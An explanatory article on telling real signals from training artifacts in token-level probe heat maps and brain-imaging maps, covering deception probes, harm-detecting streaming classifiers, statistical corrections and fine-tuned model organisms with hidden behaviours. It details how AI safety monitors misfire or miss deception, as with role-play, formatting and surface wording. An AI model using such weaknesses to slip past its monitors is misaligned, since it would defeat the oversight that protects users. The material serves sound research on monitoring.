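# How to tell real structure from training artifacts in token-level and spatial model outputs

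## What a localized signal is and how it can mislead

Many tools for studying or supervising AI models assign a number to each small part of an input or output, such as a word fragment in a text, a pixel in an image or a point in a scanned volume. Any such set of numbers is a fine-grained output. People usually display it as a heat map and read the hot spots as places where something is happening, such as a lie in the model's text or a tumour in an X-ray. A localized signal is a high or low value read this way. The reading is sometimes right, but training the model or the tool can also produce the pattern, which is then a training artifact, and so can the wording of the input, blurring or chance. Brain-imaging researchers faced this problem before language-model researchers did, and many of the statistical methods for telling these cases apart come from their work.

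Deception probes are a typical case. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built an interface that scores every word fragment of a conversation for deception and shows the scores as a heat map, with red for more deceptive and blue for more honest. (*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar display for invented facts, with supported names in green and suspect ones in red.) Suppose a reviewer checks a long response with the deception heat map, finds one phrase much redder than the rest, and records it as the lie.

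To build the data for this probe, Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words off 306 true statements and placed each shortened statement after two different system prompts (the instructions that open a conversation). One prompt called the assistant honest and the other called it deceptive. For example, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" appears after both. The words are identical and none of them is false, so any difference in colour between the two versions comes from the prompt. A reviewer who takes the reddest word for the false one is misreading the colours, because neither the data nor the labels identified any false words.

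### How each part gets its score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in this example), it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. The activation at a token depends on that token and everything before it, so a system prompt can change the colour of a word several sentences later.

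A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on these activations to predict a property. The simplest kind is a direction $w$ in the space of activations. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the token score is the projection

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t .$$

One way to get $w$ is to subtract the average activation of the honest examples from the average of the deceptive ones. Another is to use logistic regression to find the direction that best separates the two groups. To judge a whole response, the developer adds an aggregation rule, such as the mean of the token scores, and a threshold. The result is a monitor, a system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations to flag problems.

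Developers generally test a probe on whole responses, so the results don't measure whether the red tokens are the right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe behind the red and blue map reached 1.000 on new statements like the one about Pluto, but only 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. When Bajwa and Poesio set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms on those scenarios, the probe caught under 8% of the deceptive answers.

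Some probes learn from labels that give a location. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the training labels mark names and other entities that lack support, and each token in a marked span carries that label. A high score on a name is therefore based on training with labels for specific entities, though the marked spans are often longer than the actual error. Most deception data have only sequence-level labels, which apply to the whole text.

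A saliency map assigns each part of an input a degree of influence on the model's output. For an image classifier, the basic method computes, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. A functional MRI (fMRI) map is made of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. The scanner records a signal related to blood oxygen in each voxel every few seconds, and software then tests whether each voxel's signal rises and falls with the task.

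### Seven explanations for one red phrase

In one role-play scenario, a student who put off an assignment tells the teacher that a grandmother needed urgent surgery. If the words about the surgery are highlighted in bright red, at least seven things could be responsible, and several can be true at once.

1. The property claimed. The activations at those tokens carry information about deception, and the probe picks it up.
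2. Surface features of the input. Excuses and family emergencies are common in the deceptive training examples, so the probe gives high scores to that kind of wording.
3. The architecture. Even a network with random weights passes on which word it received, and a probe can use that to separate "surgery" from "homework".
4. The training of the model. Developers train chat models to be honest, so false answers tend to be improbable ones, and a probe for falsehood may end up scoring improbability.
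5. The training of the tool. Labels, aggregation rule and loss function all shape the scores, and some loss functions produce spikes on single tokens.
6. Smoothing. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, or someone averaged the scores over a window for display, and one high value turns into a red region.
7. Chance. In a response of several hundred tokens, some phrase has to be the reddest.

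There is direct evidence that probes can respond to surface features. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes on responses that looked deceptive but were honest in context. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the probes on a larger Llama model. In one test, an actor rehearsing a scene recites the line about the grandmother's surgery because the prompt says to. Others used sarcasm or a game of "wrong answers only". On these tasks the probes labelled between 87% and 100% of the honest responses deceptive. They did much better when the model translated or paraphrased a lie, with false positive rates below 36%. On answers in the voice of a medieval peasant, one probe had a false positive rate of 96% and the other 4%, although the probes differ only in their training data. These rates come from averages over whole responses, so they don't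 show which tokens were red. Even so, they suggest that a red excuse is weak evidence of a lie, at least with these two probes.

Training data can also teach a probe the wrong concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes they tried ranked the false, correctly formatted answers as more truthful, and the exception did worse than chance on two of the study's four other tests. They then trained a new probe on data that included false answers that followed instructions, and it scored perfectly on this test and two similar ones. This is encouraging, but passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on others. On another model,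 one older probe was nearly perfect on these three but scored far below chance when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

### Null hypotheses and surrogates, with eight tokens

Assessing the effects of chance and smoothing requires statistics, but a toy example is enough to introduce the terms. In this example, a response has eight tokens, and a fact-checker who has not seen the probe's output marks tokens 5 to 8 as a false claim. The probe gives high scores to those four tokens and low scores to the rest.

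The null hypothesis is that the claimed effect is absent, which here means that the high scores are unrelated to where the false claim is. A surrogate is an artificial data set in which the null hypothesis holds by construction, such as the same eight scores in random order. The test statistic is the number we compare between the real data and the surrogates, in this case how many of the marked tokens score high. In the real data, four do. There are 70 ways to place four high scores among eight positions, and only one puts all four on the marked tokens. The p-value is the share of surrogates with a count at least as high as the real one, so it is 1/70, or about 0.014. A p-value this small means that such a match would be rare if the null hypothesis were true, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

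With longer texts nobody can list every arrangement. The analyst draws $B$ surrogates at random, counts the number $k$ that match or beat the real value, and computes

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 99 surrogates do as well, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the estimate above zero and, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, keeps the test valid for any number of surrogates. Using few surrogates only makes the p-value coarser. With 20, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

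Now suppose that this probe's high scores always come in one unbroken run. This is an extreme form of autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby values to be alike. A run of four can start at only five places in an eight-token text, and one of the five covers the false claim exactly, so the p-value for the same data is now 0.2. The first calculation was wrong because shuffling broke up the run of high scores, which occurs in the real scores whether or not anyone is lying.

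In real models, nearby tokens tend to have similar activations. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation in two language models. A token score is a projection of the activation onto a direction, so nearby tokens will probably have similar scores too, though how similar depends on the direction.

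### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration that chance can produce a localized signal in a map used a dead salmon. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The photographs alternated with twelve-second rests, and the scanner recorded 140 volumes. The analysis was standard for the time. Software aligned the images, smoothed them with an 8 mm filter, and tested at each voxel whether the signal differed between photographs and rest. The researchers kept voxels with p below 0.001 that lay in groups of at least three.

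Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. In their later journal paper, Bennett and colleagues also report a smaller patch in the spinal column.

The number of tests largely explains the result. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests on pure noise give about eight false positives on average. The total can reach sixteen because blurring makes neighbouring voxels cross the threshold together, so false positives come in clumps and their number varies widely from scan to scan. The analysis also did not correct for autocorrelation over time, an omission that can make individual p-values too small. The noise was uneven as well. Voxels with a stronger average signal varied more (a correlation of 0.54), and the most variable ones were grouped together. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* puts a typical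 human experiment at over 100,000 tests, enough for up to 100 false voxels at the same threshold.

Bennett and colleagues then repeated the test with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. One controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of even a single false positive anywhere in the map. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which for the salmon would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.000006. That is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels have nearly identical values, so the researchers instead used random field theory, which estimates how smooth the map is and calculates how high the peaks in equally smooth noise would be. The other correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxel passed under either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the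 limit from 5% to 25%.

Every major software package already included methods to correct for multiple comparisons, but by one count, 67 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not use them. A later count, cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found no formal correction in 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012.

### What a correction leaves untouched

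A correction for multiple comparisons addresses chance and, if it allows for smoothness, part of the smoothing problem, but it doesn't address the other explanations. The probes that flag a recital as deceptive do so repeatedly, and more data would only make the effect more significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction using a randomly initialized language model. Some of the model's activations correlated weakly with the sentiment of film reviews, and a correction would remove those correlations. The harder cases are effects that are far above chance but no larger than those a random network produces.

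The reviewer can also be misled by using the heat map to choose which phrase to test. In the eight-token example, the fact-checker marked the claim before seeing any scores. If the reviewer instead picks the reddest four-token phrase, and high scores always come in a run of four, then every surrogate contains a phrase just as red, so the p-value is 1. Bennett and colleagues warn about the equivalent mistake in brain imaging, which is picking voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then reporting how strongly they correlate.

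Corrections also rest on assumptions about the noise that can be wrong. Eklund and colleagues reported inflated false positive rates in several common fMRI packages. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, added that results from random field theory depend heavily on the voxel size used when resampling the images, which many users leave at the software's default.

### Artifact relative to what claim

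Scientists often use the word "artifact", but the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science and found none, according to WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*. Whether a pattern is an artifact depends on the claim it is used to support. It is an artifact if something other than the claimed property produced it. The salmon's sixteen voxels are an artifact if the claim is that the fish was judging emotions, but they are evidence for the claim that uncorrected analysis finds activity in noise. A probe that tracks obedience to formatting rules fails as a lie detector but might do well as a detector of obedience.

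Whether a score is correct depends on the definition of a lie as well as on the data. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie when it contradicts what the model says in its default assistant role, because the user gets the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, and a low score on that sentence is a miss. If the question is instead whether the character is sincere, the sentence is honest and the low score is correct.

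Stronger claims also need stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues separate claims about what a model does, what its behaviour causes downstream, and why the behaviour happens. A measurement is enough to show that a probe scores a phrase high. Showing that the phrase would mislead a user usually requires human readers, and showing that a direction in the activations makes the model deceive requires an experiment that changes the activations and observes the output. Red on the word "Pluto" supports none of these claims about a lie, but it is good evidence that the system prompt told the assistant to be deceptive.

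## How labels and loss functions decide which tokens or voxels stand out

Most training data for misuse and deception probes has one label per text, but the trained probe scores every token. If a 3,000-token conversation is labeled "harmful", many arrangements of scores fit that label equally well, such as a high score on one word, high scores across a paragraph, or slightly raised scores on every token. Which arrangement the probe learns depends on the aggregation rule, the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) and the activations, and only the activations can carry information about where the harm is.

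*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token but is trained on labels for entire exchanges, meaning the user's messages and the model's response together. The probe runs on the activations of Anthropic's model Claude while Claude writes. The system needs a score at every token so that it can stop an answer about chemical or biological weapons partway through.

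To see what training does with such labels, take the token score $w \cdot h_t$ and add a constant $b$:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b .$$

This kind of score is called a logit, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals $\log(1+e^{-z})$ when the label is positive and $\log(1+e^{z})$ when it is negative. A confident wrong answer therefore produces a large loss, while a logit of 0 produces a loss of 0.693 for either label.

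### Aggregation rules

The table applies five common rules to two invented sets of four logits. One set has a single spike and the other is flat.

| Rule | Formula | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 4 | 1 |
| Softmax | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_s e^{z_s}$ | 3.79 | 1 |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t = e^{m_t}/\sum_s e^{m_s}$ | between 0 and 4 | 1 |
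| Maximum of rolling means, $n = 2$ | $\max_t \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} z_{t-k}$ | 2 | 1 |

With the mean, the two sets are indistinguishable. For a linear probe, the mean of the logits equals $w \cdot \bar h + b$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation of the text, so the loss depends on the activations only through their average. A heat map of one text displays only the differences between tokens, $w \cdot (h_t - \bar h)$, which do not affect the loss. These differences can still be informative, because if some kind of activation is more common in harmful texts, $w$ will tilt towards it and tokens with that activation will score high. But a word will also score high if the people who wrote the harmful examples happened to use it often.

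Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same gap. It trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and its loss depends on each response only through a sum over tokens. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, notes that a good total doesn't show which tokens produced it. The terms at different positions also aren't comparable, because each includes a quantity that changes along the text. The study therefore holds a token and everything before it fixed and compares different models on that token.

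Taking the mean also dilutes strong scores in long texts. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token text have a logit of 4 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.04. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a maximum instead to avoid this dilution on very long prompts to Google's Gemini. They also found that attention weighting raised too many false alarms on long inputs. If a developer trains a probe with a maximum, only the highest-scoring token in each text affects the loss at each step, and the other tokens get whatever scores the probe's direction happens to give them.

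Attention complicates heat maps because $m_t$ comes from another learned direction, which gives each token a weight as well as a logit. A token can therefore have a high logit and almost no influence on the final prediction. Kramár and colleagues also apply attention weights within windows of ten tokens and then take the maximum over the windows.

Developers sometimes fit a probe on one choice of tokens and score new texts using another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted each probe's direction to the last token of each text. On new texts, scoring the last token was significantly better than taking the maximum or the mean over all tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never significantly worse. The study didn't try fitting a direction to all positions, which might have worked fine. Its results show that a direction can work at the position where it was fitted and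 much less well elsewhere, so a heat map made from a last-token probe needs its own validation.

### The loss in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues don't reduce an exchange to one number during training. They compute a loss at every position and then weight the losses. First they replace each logit with a rolling mean over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k} .$$

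Then they compute

$$L = \sum_t a_t\, \ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}} ,$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, copied to every position. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Near zero, the highest-scoring position takes all the weight; at very large values, all positions count equally. The published probe uses $\tau = 1$. (This is not the softmax rule in the table above, which weights the logits and computes one loss at the end.)

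An example with four tokens shows how much the weighting matters. We assume the label is positive and ignore the rolling mean for now. The table gives the loss for several possible maps.

| Logits | Loss on the mean logit | Per-token loss, equal weights | Per-token loss, softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.313 | 0.524 | 0.053 |
| (−3, −3, −3, 4) | 1.502 | 2.291 | 0.026 |
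| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The top two rows have the same mean, so a loss on the mean can't distinguish them. Equal weighting gives the flat map the lower loss, because the spike's three tokens at 0 each have a loss of 0.693. Softmax weighting gives the spike the lower loss by a factor of about six, because the fourth token holds 95% of the weight. The text is the same in both columns, so switching from one loss to the other changes which kind of map training favors.

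In the third row, lowering the three quiet tokens from 0 to −3 reduces the softmax-weighted loss further, to 0.026, even though the label is positive. So even if all four tokens were equally harmful, a map with one red token and three deep blue ones would have almost as low a loss as an all-red map, whose loss is 0.018. Blue regions in a flagged text are therefore weak evidence that those regions are harmless.

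### The shared prefix

Cunningham and colleagues chose this weighting because equal weights push the probe towards giving a harmless opening an even chance of harm. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless passage, but one goes on to give dangerous instructions and has a positive label, while the other stays harmless and has a negative one. Activations don't depend on later text, so the probe has to give both openings the same scores. With equal weights, the combined loss at each shared token is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of harm. This loss is smallest at $p = 0.5$.

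With softmax weights, the opening can keep a low score. If its tokens score −3 and the dangerous part reaches 4, the positive exchange has the loss in the third row, 0.026 instead of 2.291. The harmless exchange, at −3 throughout, has a loss of 0.049. But the loss penalizes spikes in harmless exchanges heavily. With a negative label, the map (0, 0, 0, 4) has a loss of 3.85, compared with only 1.31 for the flat map (1, 1, 1, 1). This penalty suits a system in which a single flag cuts off everything after it.

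A score of 0.5 for the opening is exactly right as a forecast of how the whole exchange will be labelled, because half of the exchanges that begin this way turn out harmful. If the share were 10%, equal weighting would push the opening towards 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues treat 0.5 as a mistake because the opening itself contains no harm. The two kinds of probe produce similar-looking heat maps, but an equally weighted probe estimates whether the exchange will turn out harmful, while a softmax-weighted one is closer to a detector of harm that has already appeared.

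### What a linear probe can draw

The four-token example lets each logit vary independently, but a linear probe uses one direction $w$ for all tokens in all texts. Two tokens with the same activation therefore get the same score, even if different scores would lower the loss. Neighbouring activations also tend to be similar, as Lubana and colleagues found, and this limits how sharp a spike can be.

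Because the direction is shared across texts, a term that spikes in a harmful text will get a similar score in a harmless one if the activations are similar, and a spike in a harmless text raises the loss a lot. The spikes that survive training should therefore be at activations that are common in positive exchanges and rare in negative ones. This gives some protection against meaningless spikes, but it reflects only frequencies in the training data. A term that appears mostly in dangerous requests can spike even if the term itself is not the dangerous part. Retraining with a different loss is one way to find out whether a particular spike comes from the activations or from the weighting.

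Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges, written by testers whose work had not been used in training. The weighting and the rolling mean each improved detection, and using both worked best. However, the researchers counted a harmful exchange as caught if the probe flagged it at any point, even on an innocent word. The result is therefore good evidence that the two methods help probes identify harmful exchanges, but hardly any evidence that they help locate the harmful words.

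### How a rolling mean moves a spike

The rolling mean includes only the current token and earlier ones, since the later tokens don't exist yet when the system needs a score. Suppose one token has a logit of 16 and all the others 0. A 16-token rolling mean is 1 at that token and at the 15 after it, then drops back to 0. The spike becomes a low plateau, mostly on tokens that follow the one responsible.

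Longer passages shift as well. If 40 tokens in a row have a logit of 4, the rolling mean takes 16 tokens to reach 4. A display that colours everything at 2 or above would start colouring at the eighth token of the passage and stop eight tokens after its end. Eight tokens is roughly a clause in English, which is enough to put the colour on the wrong sentence.

At deployment, Cunningham and colleagues instead use an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number. Each new score is a fixed fraction of the current logit plus the remaining fraction of the previous score, so a spike shows up immediately and then fades. A later probe, discussed below, applies this average on top of the 16-token mean, with a fraction of 0.1. The score then peaks 15 tokens after an isolated spike, at about a twentieth of the spike's height.

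Showing the raw logits instead removes the delay, but the way the score is divided among the tokens in a window is still a by-product of training, because the loss was computed only on averages over 16 tokens. The same is true of a whole text under the mean rule. Neighbouring averages also share 15 of their 16 tokens, so they provide far fewer independent values than there are tokens.

### Asking for more than one bright spot

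In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues, including Cunningham and Wei, argue that probes like this one rely on a few high-scoring tokens. A harmless conversation between biologists is full of words that also occur in dangerous requests, and one such word can set off an alarm. False alarms persisted in the earlier work even though its training data included a substantial amount of harmless biology, so He and colleagues attribute them partly to the aggregation rule.

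They keep the 16-token rolling means and change what happens next. Top-K pooling averages the $K$ highest windows, with $K = 8$, and computes one cross-entropy loss per exchange from the result:

$$z_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t .$$

They then add a penalty on uneven scores,

$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2) ,$$

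where $\mu$ is the average of the $\bar z_t$ with the same weights $p_t$. This is a variance in which high-scoring windows count for more. The penalty applies to harmless exchanges only. A harmful exchange may have evidence in several separate places, such as a request early on and details much later, and He and colleagues didn't want to flatten that.

They compared the method with five other probes (mean, softmax, attention, the windowed attention probe of Kramár and colleagues, and the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*) and with language models fine-tuned as classifiers. At a 1% false positive rate, the method found 35.55% more true positives than strong streaming baselines, which are probes that can score a text as it appears. This gain is relative, so it would raise a detection rate of 60% to about 81%. The baseline AUROC was already 97.40%, so a probe can have a high AUROC and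 still miss many positives when false alarms have to be rare.

The separate contributions of Top-K pooling and the penalty are smaller and less certain. On chemical-weapons data, He and colleagues measured them with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 73.45 with the earlier loss to 75.52 with Top-K pooling and 76.22 with the penalty added. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 78.93 to 80.96 to 81.68, but the standard deviation between runs was over 2.5 points for both new versions, so the gain from the penalty could be noise. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 74.69, below its score with Top-K pooling alone.

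Top-K pooling doesn't necessarily require several pieces of evidence, because its windows overlap. In the example with a single logit of 16, sixteen consecutive windows have a mean of 1, so the top eight windows can all get their high means from the same word. By the formula, one isolated spike scores as high under Top-K pooling as under a maximum over windows. The measured gains are real, but they don't prove that the probe has stopped depending on single words.

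Whether smoother evidence is more accurate depends on how the property is spread through a text. Instructions for making a weapon run over many sentences, so a rule that discounts isolated peaks suits them reasonably well. An invented surname or a wrong dose may be only one or two tokens long, so the same rule would suppress it. The results roughly follow this pattern across data sets. On an in-house set of biology conversations with Llama, the new probe scored 68.29 and the best of the older probes 53.53. On MT Samples, one of six test sets for general high-stakes situations, it scored 79.92, behind the plain mean at 88.48 and attention at 90.30. He and colleagues suggest that shorter texts and looser definitions explain the weaker results on the general sets.

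Smooth scores can also mislead in the cases smoothing is meant for. He and colleagues report that their probe still does worse on long professional conversations dense with technical terms, where harmless talk produces sustained high scores that resemble planning. A steady red region in such a conversation is therefore no more reliable than a spike. Training also explicitly flattened the scores of harmless exchanges, so an even map on new harmless text reflects the penalty and is not a separate finding about the text. These measurements all concern whole exchanges, so they don't test whether the probe puts its high scores in the right places.

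### A case where the right tokens are known

Formatting makes that test possible because a simple pattern-matching program can mark exactly which tokens belong to each style. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a language model from picking up formatting habits from its training data, so they built detectors for bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. With exact labels for each style, they could train similar probes with different supervision and check all of them token by token.

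The table shows their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that the probe flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training signal | Bold | Emoji | Rule | Table | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Linear, one label per response | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Linear, pairwise loss | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
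| Linear, one label per token | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Token labels give higher F1 scores than response labels for every style, and the margin is large for tables. Most of this difference doesn't show up in AUROC, which is above 0.92 in every cell, even where the F1 for em dashes is 0.41. This is because the styled tokens are rare. For example, if 20 of 1,000 tokens are bold and a probe finds 18 of them with a false positive rate of 3%, about 29 of its 47 flags are wrong and its F1 is 0.54. Bhalla and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same examples they used for scoring, so all of these F1 values are slightly inflated.

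The contrastive pairwise loss, $-\log \sigma(z_p - z_n)$, compares the score $z_p$ of a positive example with the score $z_n$ of a negative example. Bhalla and colleagues define it for pairs of tokens and for pairs of whole responses, but their results don't separate the two, so the lower scores may come from the contrast or from coarser labels. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so zero has no special meaning for such a probe, and a heat map that changes from blue to red at zero does so at an arbitrary point.

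The probes detected each style well, but they were not specific to it. When Bhalla and colleagues used the pairwise probes to remove tokens of one style, such as bold, from the training signal, the resulting model also used the other styles less. They describe the linear probes as acting like a general "style probe", even though the negative examples for each probe included one of the other four styles.

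These cases are easy because nobody disputes which characters are an em dash. For deception, people would first have to agree on which words of a misleading answer are deceptive. If a probe with response-level labels reaches an F1 of only 0.65 on tables, where the answer is visible on the page, there is little reason to assume it would locate deception more accurately.

### One age for every voxel

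The same problem arises spatially in brain scans. A "brain age" model estimates a person's age from an MRI scan of brain structure. Researchers study the gap between the estimate and the real age, which tends to be larger in people with dementia. Most models give one number per brain, but a map would be more useful because regions may age at different rates, a pattern that *A review of artificial intelligence-based brain age estimation and its applications* calls mosaic aging.

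*Local Brain-Age* (Popescu, Glocker and colleagues, 2021) maps predicted age across the brain using a U-Net, a neural network that takes in an image and gives an output for each point in it. Nobody knows the true age of a particular voxel. The stated aim is to predict chronological age locally, and the loss is the absolute difference between the person's age and the prediction at each voxel, which implies that every voxel of a 70-year-old's brain had the same target, 70. The token-level equivalent is copying an exchange's label to every token with equal weights.

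A model with a perfect score on the training loss would therefore produce a completely flat map for a healthy person, because the loss treats any variation across that person's voxels as error. In 692 healthy people, the median error was 9.5 years, compared with about 3 for the best models that give a single number. Errors were around 7 years in the prefrontal cortex and near the fluid-filled ventricles, and larger in the occipital lobe, the cerebellum and the brainstem.

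A prediction error can be informative if it reflects the tissue. If a patient's hippocampus has shrunk to a size typical of 80-year-olds, the gap between a prediction of 80 there and the patient's actual age is useful. But errors can also vary between regions because the network can learn more about age from some regions than from others. Where the scan contains no information about age, the prediction with the smallest expected absolute error is the median age of the training set. If that median is 45 and the person scanned is a healthy 75-year-old, an uninformative region gets a prediction of 45, a gap of −30 years, and a very informative region gets one close to 75. The first region then looks much younger than the second on the map, although no part of this person's brain is ageing unusually.

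Popescu and colleagues discuss this effect, known as regression dilution, which makes old people look too young and young people too old. The standard correction for whole-brain models failed at the voxel level, so they took 200 healthy people from outside the training set, grouped them mostly into five-year age bands, and computed each band's average gap between predicted and actual age at each voxel. Subtracting that average from a new person's map removes the typical bias at that voxel and age, but it doesn't make regions equally sensitive. If the network gives nearly the same prediction for the brainstem whatever the scan looks like, the corrected gap there will be close to zero for everyone, even a patient whose brainstem has deteriorated.

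Some of the maps' smoothness also comes from the processing and training. The software blurred the scans with a 4 mm filter. The network then read blocks of 52 voxels on a side to predict the central 12, so neighbouring predictions draw on almost the same input. Early in training, an extra loss also rewarded a single correct age for each block. Popescu and colleagues acknowledge that predictions within a block were very similar and that the real resolution is coarser than one voxel. *Association between cardiovascular disease risk, regional brain age gap, and cognition* uses a different pipeline that averages the predictions of overlapping blocks, which blurs the map again.

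There is reasonable evidence that some of the local variation reflects local tissue. Healthy people with a smaller amygdala tended to have an older predicted age there (a correlation of −0.48), and the hippocampus was similar, at −0.42 on the left and −0.46 on the right. For the caudate, another deep structure, the correlations were only −0.13 and −0.19. The maps were also highly repeatable when the same people returned to the same scanner about a month later, with a median reliability of 0.98, but a training artifact would repeat just as well. Between two scanners of different makes, the median reliability fell to 0.76, so some of the pattern comes from the scanner.

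Some of the group statistics need more caution. Averaged over the brain, the gaps did not differ significantly between people with Alzheimer's disease and people with stable mild impairment (p = 0.41). When Popescu and colleagues treated the group averages at individual voxels as the observations, the same comparison gave a t statistic of 272 with about 970,000 degrees of freedom. But neighbouring voxels have nearly identical values, so they are not independent observations, and the groups contained only 78 and 29 people.

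Other researchers have since used the trained network. *Individual-level brain phenotypes in first-episode mania*, for instance, applies it to psychiatric patients to obtain a map for each person. Comparing regions within such a map, for example to conclude that a patient's hippocampus is older than their cerebellum, mixes ageing with differences in how well the network estimates age in each region. Comparing the same voxel between people of the same age is safer, for much the same reason that the study of medical image models compared different models on one fixed token. But even this comparison can't reveal anything in a region where the network never learned to estimate age.

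## Patterns left by training the model and the analysis tool

A monitor reads activations that earlier training has shaped. Even with perfect labels and a well-chosen loss, a probe can pick up an offset that fine-tuning added to activations on unrelated text, or a huge value that the architecture produces at the first token of almost any input. The learned dictionaries that researchers use to break activations into readable parts also have training artifacts.

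### Fine-tuning traces in unrelated text

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. Safety researchers use it to build model organisms, models with a known odd behaviour such as a false belief, and then test whether an analysis method can find that behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these models carry a trace of their training topic in their activations, even on unrelated text. The paper's method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the model from before and after fine-tuning but none of the fine-tuning data.

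1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. At each position $j$, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the $N$ samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right).$$

3. Turn this vector into words. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to it and lists the most likely tokens. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy into a prompt that repeats words, and records which word the model predicts next.
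4. Add a multiple of the vector to every activation while the fine-tuned model answers 20 unrelated prompts. The multiple is the largest one that leaves the text coherent.

The averaging cancels most of what is particular to each text and keeps whatever fine-tuning changed in all of them. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began with a cozy cat coffee.

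The study covered 33 model organisms, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, six concealed a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model.

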